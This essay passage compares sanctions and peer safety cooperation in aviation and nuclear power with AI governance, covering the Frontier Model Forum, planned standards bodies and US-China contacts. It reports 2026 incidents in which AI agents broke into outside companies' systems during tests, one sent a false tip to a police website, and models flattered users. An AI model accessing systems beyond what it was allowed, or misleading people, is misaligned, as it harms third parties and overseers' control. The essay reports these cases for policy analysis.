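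The main reason for caution is that governments impose sanctions on states that are at war, in crisis or badly run, and such states might have had worse accidents anyway. Nondemocracies may also face harsher and longer sanctions than democracies, so elections may not explain the difference between the two groups. Damage also depends on where accidents happen as well as how many there are.

The findings still matter for policy because how sanctions raise risk affects whether exemptions for safety parts can help. If sanctions raise the risk by making companies poorer, letting those companies buy a few safety parts will not remove that risk. A Russian airline with an exemption to buy brakes would still have lost its routes to Europe and the income from them.

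### Should safety be exempt?

In 2025, Russia asked ICAO's members to ease the sanctions on aircraft parts, arguing that they endanger passengers. Russia has an obvious interest in making this argument, but it still deserves an answer. Passengers did not start the war, some of them are foreigners, and a crash can also kill people on the ground. ICAO's system is based on the idea that states maintain the same minimum safety standards even when they are hostile to one another.

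American sanctions on Iran allow the Treasury to license, case by case, goods and services for the safety of American-made airliners. After an interim nuclear agreement with Iran in November 2013, Boeing and General Electric received licences to supply parts and repair engines. But sanctions had also kept Iran from buying new Western aircraft, so its airlines flew old ones and Russian types. In July 2009 a Tupolev flown by Caspian Airlines, which a licence for Boeing parts would not have helped, crashed and killed 168 people. Access to newer aircraft might have prevented those deaths.

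The case against an exemption is that parts which make an aircraft safer also keep it in service. New brakes let a Russian airline sell more tickets, pay more tax and carry more soldiers to their bases. Once the brakes are in the airline's store, no foreign official can check which aircraft gets them. Some of the aircraft were also taken from their owners, who can't reasonably be expected to help maintain them. And an exemption rewards a government for threatening to fly its citizens in unsafe aircraft when it could ground those aircraft.

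That last point is the strongest, and it applies much more to aircraft than to reactors. An airliner is safe once it is parked, but a reactor needs power, pumps and trained people for years after it shuts down, as the crew at Zaporizhzhia has found. Radiation from a reactor accident would also cross borders, while most victims of a Russian domestic crash would be Russian. EU sanctions partly follow this distinction, since many make exceptions for the operation and safety of civil nuclear plants. Self-interest also played a part, because several EU countries ran VVERs on Russian fuel.

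Safety advice and warnings should be exempt from sanctions in both industries. They cost almost nothing to send and do little to keep aircraft flying that would otherwise be grounded. A regulator that hides a known defect from a hostile state puts passengers at risk for no gain. The EU accepted a version of this exemption in July 2022, when it amended its sanctions to allow technical assistance to Russia that ICAO needs for its standards work.

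Airliner parts are harder to exempt from sanctions. A government could license them for named aircraft on condition that independent inspectors follow each part to the aircraft and see the old one removed. Russia would probably refuse such inspectors during the war, and its airlines have less reason to accept inspections when they can get smuggled parts. Parts are also useful in negotiations. In September 2025 the United States lifted its sanctions on Belavia, the Belarusian state airline, which wanted parts for its Boeings, and Belarus released 52 prisoners. The United States would have had less to offer if parts had already been permanently exempt.

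## Whether the same conditions hold for artificial intelligence

Ding and Li think their model applies to artificial intelligence only if AI developers come to share a reputation for safety, so that one company's accident damages the others. They name the Frontier Model Forum, an association of American companies that build the most capable AI models, as a body that could then do for AI what WANO does for reactors.

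When Ding spoke to Schmidt Sciences, it was hard to test whether the same conditions held for AI. He said that nobody yet had "a concrete scenario of what an AI accident looks like", and that in other industries new institutions usually followed only after a severe loss of life. In 2026 several developers disclosed real AI incidents. None was remotely comparable to Chernobyl, but less severe accidents can also lead to new institutions. Three Mile Island released little radiation and still led to the founding of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

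### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

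ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes how a small Claude model, practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

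Reporting laws did little to make these AI incidents public. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* explains that the public learned of them from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the companies they had breached. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. An air crash, by contrast, leads to an official inquiry that other countries can join.

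### One company's problem or everyone's

Regulators investigating past conduct have mostly focused on particular companies. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC later said that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to formally investigate the same two companies. Google and Meta had also confirmed break-ins, so European officials evidently do not treat all developers alike.

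Lawmakers, however, have responded by proposing rules for the whole industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in the US Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills would cover every developer of advanced models, including those that have never had a break-in. A careful company could therefore end up paying for a careless one's failures, as oil companies did after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. But the incidents cannot be the only cause of the bills, since lawmakers were already proposing such rules before 2026.

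The companies' leaders also act as if they share a problem. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan that called for independent testing before release and a single body to set standards, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. They may fear shared blame, and they may also want rules that large companies can afford to follow but smaller ones cannot.

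Share prices, the usual measure of shared reputation, are of little help for AI developers. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when it disclosed its incidents, and Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. Customers' behaviour would be more informative. If OpenAI's customers moved to Google after the Hugging Face breach, AI developers resemble airlines on the same route. If businesses put off buying AI agents from any developer, they are more like reactor operators. OpenAI's sales would fall in both cases, so a useful survey would have to ask customers what, if anything, they bought instead.

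Even if American developers share a reputation, it may not extend to China. A Chinese critic can treat the incidents as an American failure. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong objects that Anthropic also claimed "the moral high ground" when it restricted access to its Mythos model, and that the US system relies mainly on American institutions' standards for American products. If Chinese customers and officials agree, a breach by OpenAI does not harm DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. Ding and Li's theory explains help between rivals only where the damage crosses the border, as it did after Fukushima.

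### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to joint work, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*. These are the entry conditions of a certification club, whereas WANO also admits operators whose commitment to safety is in doubt.

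The Forum's members exchange information in private. In 2025 they agreed to tell one another about flaws in their models, outside threats and worrying new capabilities. But the Forum has nothing like WANO's review visits.

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information about Chinese companies' attempts to copy their models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. There is a safety argument for this, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. Their cooperation also shows that fierce competitors can exchange sensitive information when they all stand to lose. But they were cooperating against companies that a worldwide association would need as members, whereas WANO included Soviet operators from the start.

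Outside the Forum, OpenAI and Anthropic have come closer to peer review. In the summer of 2025 each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and in August both published the results. The tests exposed weaknesses, including models that flattered users or cooperated with harmful requests. But the companies examined each other's products, not each other's working practices. Such tests would probably not have revealed that a company's cybersecurity exercises had an open connection to the internet.

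### A planned standards authority

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

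The companies modelled the planned authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency oversees it. The planned authority, by contrast, would have no government oversight, and the companies have not said how it would enforce its standards. Stan reports that they first wanted a federal role, but that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without a regulator to back it, the authority would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years more than INPO.

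Membership is a problem for the AI safety organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to entry. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create such bodies mainly to answer public concern.

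The White House has meanwhile obtained promises of internal controls and independent audits from a wider group. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made these commitments after a September meeting with President Trump, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. This could produce the first regular outside reviews across the American industry. Their value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and who reads their reports. INPO's evaluations influenced utilities partly because the utilities' insurer could read them.

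### Where Chinese and American developers meet

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties agree on a goal and pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Most contact on safety between Chinese and American developers has been coordination.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises by developers. China's Zhipu AI signed alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments that closely mirrored the Seoul ones, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The text had thus spread between rivals within seven months, but the safety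 standard has spread only if companies such as DeepSeek have also changed how they test their models.

Researchers have cooperated across borders more than companies have. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The Singapore government has brought scientists together to agree on research priorities. Its first meeting, in 2025, included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Chinese universities. A second followed in May 2026, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people from Huawei, Fudan University and Zhejiang University. Shared research priorities can help both sides work on the same problems, but they do not require any laboratory to admit visitors.

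China also has the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner. The Carnegie Endowment traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. The association links research institutions and represents China in discussions abroad, so it could help arrange exchanges between companies, but it is not an association of companies.

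The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this agreement does not cover how AI companies isolate their tests. Chinese leaders have continued to call for international rules. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, who warned in 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. But by the time Xi opened a large AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the two countries were taking tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures against each other's frontier models, according to DigiChina's *Forum*.

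On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the document lacks enforcement power. WANO also had little enforcement power at first, but its members soon visited one another's plants.

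Public rankings cover both countries without requiring either to cooperate. For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has a panel of independent reviewers grade the leading developers. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the best grade, a C+, and DeepSeek and Zhipu AI each received an F. The institute published a new edition in July 2026. Ding thinks this kind of public shaming works less well than private comparison. It may still embarrass a company into publishing a safety policy, but outside graders depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal.

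| | Chinese side | American side | Confidential review of developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | No members | All members | None, though members share some information privately |
| Seoul commitments | Zhipu AI signed | Most leading developers signed | None |
| Singapore Consensus | Company and university researchers | Company and university researchers | None |
| China's safety association | Mainly research institutions | No members | None |
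| Official talks | Government | Government | None |
| Paris Call | Government did not sign | Some developers signed, government did not | None |
| AI Safety Index | Graded from outside | Graded from outside | None, grades are public |

Ding and Li's model requires a body whose members come from both countries and compare themselves with one another in private. The bodies that include both countries do not review their members privately, and the Forum, which comes closest to private exchange, has no Chinese members.

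### What makes AI safety harder to share

Some safety methods also make a model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer. This makes the model both better behaved and more useful, so a company that teaches the method to a rival improves the rival's product. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon raise a different problem, because they may require classified information. A partner might also hide a back door in software that the two sides build together.

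The practices that made American reactors safer also helped them produce more electricity. Utilities kept sharing these practices anyway, and this did them little harm because most sold electricity in separate territories. Governments have more reason to worry about sharing safety methods that also make AI more capable. A Soviet reactor that ran more hours a year did not threaten the United States, but a more capable Chinese model might have military uses.

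The risk depends on the subject, however. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of research and judged that two might suit cooperation between rivals: shared protocols, and ways to verify what another party is doing with AI. They did not measure how much either would improve safety. A checklist for isolating tests may be another candidate, since several of the 2026 incidents happened because a test was not properly cut off from the internet. Such a checklist would reveal almost nothing about how a company trains its models.

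A visiting team would be more intrusive than a checklist. Reviewers from a competing developer might see training methods that cost billions of dollars to work out. A company could show them only its security and testing, or use independent auditors instead. Both are reasonable compromises, though auditors who have never run a frontier laboratory will know less about the shortcuts such laboratories take than people who have.

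Antitrust law is another obstacle. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict supply, and a joint decision to delay powerful models could look like such an agreement. The nuclear utilities faced less antitrust risk because governments already limited competition between them. Exchanging incident reports carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates, which is a reason to start with the reports. Congress could also write an exemption.

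Open weights have no good parallel in aviation. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish them so that anyone can run and alter the model. Regulators can ground a fleet if Boeing finds a fault in an airliner, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of strangers have downloaded. The weakest operator may then be an unknown user who has removed the safeguards, and no association can send that person a review team. An association could still influence the fairly small number of companies that can afford to train such models, but only before they publish the weights.

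AI developers also lack agreed performance indicators. WANO can compare plants because they agree on what counts as an unplanned shutdown. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, but that number means little without a common definition. The company that searches its records most thoroughly will probably find the most incidents and look the worst. This problem seems solvable, since INPO also took a few years to give chief executives a set of indicators, and the planned standards authority intends to set rules for reporting incidents.

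Competition for customers is probably the most serious difference. In the earlier worked example, a $20 million measure cuts the yearly chance of an accident by 0.001, which gains its owner $10 million a year. If there are only ten companies, and new regulation after an accident would cost each of the nine rivals $2 billion, the measure also gains the rivals a combined $18 million a year. The total gain is $28 million, so the measure is worth paying for. But if each rival would also win $1.5 billion of business from the disgraced company, the rivals' combined gain falls to $4.5 million and the total to $14.5 million, so the developers have no joint reason to pay.

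Airlines also compete, yet they created the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). Research on air crashes suggests that one airline's crash hurts other airlines mainly when their routes do not overlap. By that logic, American and Chinese developers might be better placed to help each other than OpenAI and Anthropic are, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. But American and Chinese developers do compete elsewhere, and Chinese open-weight models are available worldwide.

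Boeing helped Chinese airlines because it wanted to protect its sales there. American AI developers have few Chinese customers, so they lack that commercial motive. The US government also restricts sales of the best chips to China to keep its lead in AI. A Chinese developer would therefore have to question why an American one was offering help.

### What the nuclear and aviation models can offer

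Many writers on AI governance have drawn lessons from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works and sorts them into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop it, that experts disagree about its dangers, and that it changes fast and unpredictably.

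Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance because it can supply concepts, show which policies failed, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. One example is the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. One of the reviewed works concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Dong's complaint about American-made standards suggests that this warning is apt.

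This is a good defence of reading nuclear history, but it does not show that peer review would work for AI, which does require similar conditions. Some of the differences on the critics' list matter less when AI is compared with reactor operators and airlines instead of bombs. Private companies run most American reactors and many airlines, so private ownership is no obstacle. Difficulty of detection matters less when the host has invited the inspectors. But the speed of change is a real problem, because WANO aims to visit a plant every four years and a leading AI model may be out of date within a year.

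In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an equivalent of the IAEA that could inspect the most powerful AI projects and require audits. The IAEA's safety reviewers have no such power. The agency's authority to inspect comes from agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, which states accepted for reasons other than safety.

In 2023, Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues proposed an organisation modelled partly on ICAO. It would certify countries rather than companies, and its members would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries. This resembles the FAA's ratings, which worked on South Korea because it badly wanted its American routes. The threat of losing trade might work on a smaller country that depends on foreign markets, but the United States and China already restrict much of their trade in AI and would be unlikely to accept being refused certification.

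Mengesha (2026), in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect joint responses when prevention fails. Everyone benefits from a better response, but the few who have to pay for it spend too little because the benefits are shared. Mengesha proposes commitments made in advance, shared procedures and permanent places to coordinate, drawing partly on nuclear safety.

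Two rivals could begin with a simple communication link, like the one set up between air traffic controllers after the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, the hospital's defenders would need to learn quickly that it was a runaway test and how to stop it. Staff at a contact point in each country could pass on that information. This would cost little and reveal no training methods, though the Chinese side would still have to believe what it was told.
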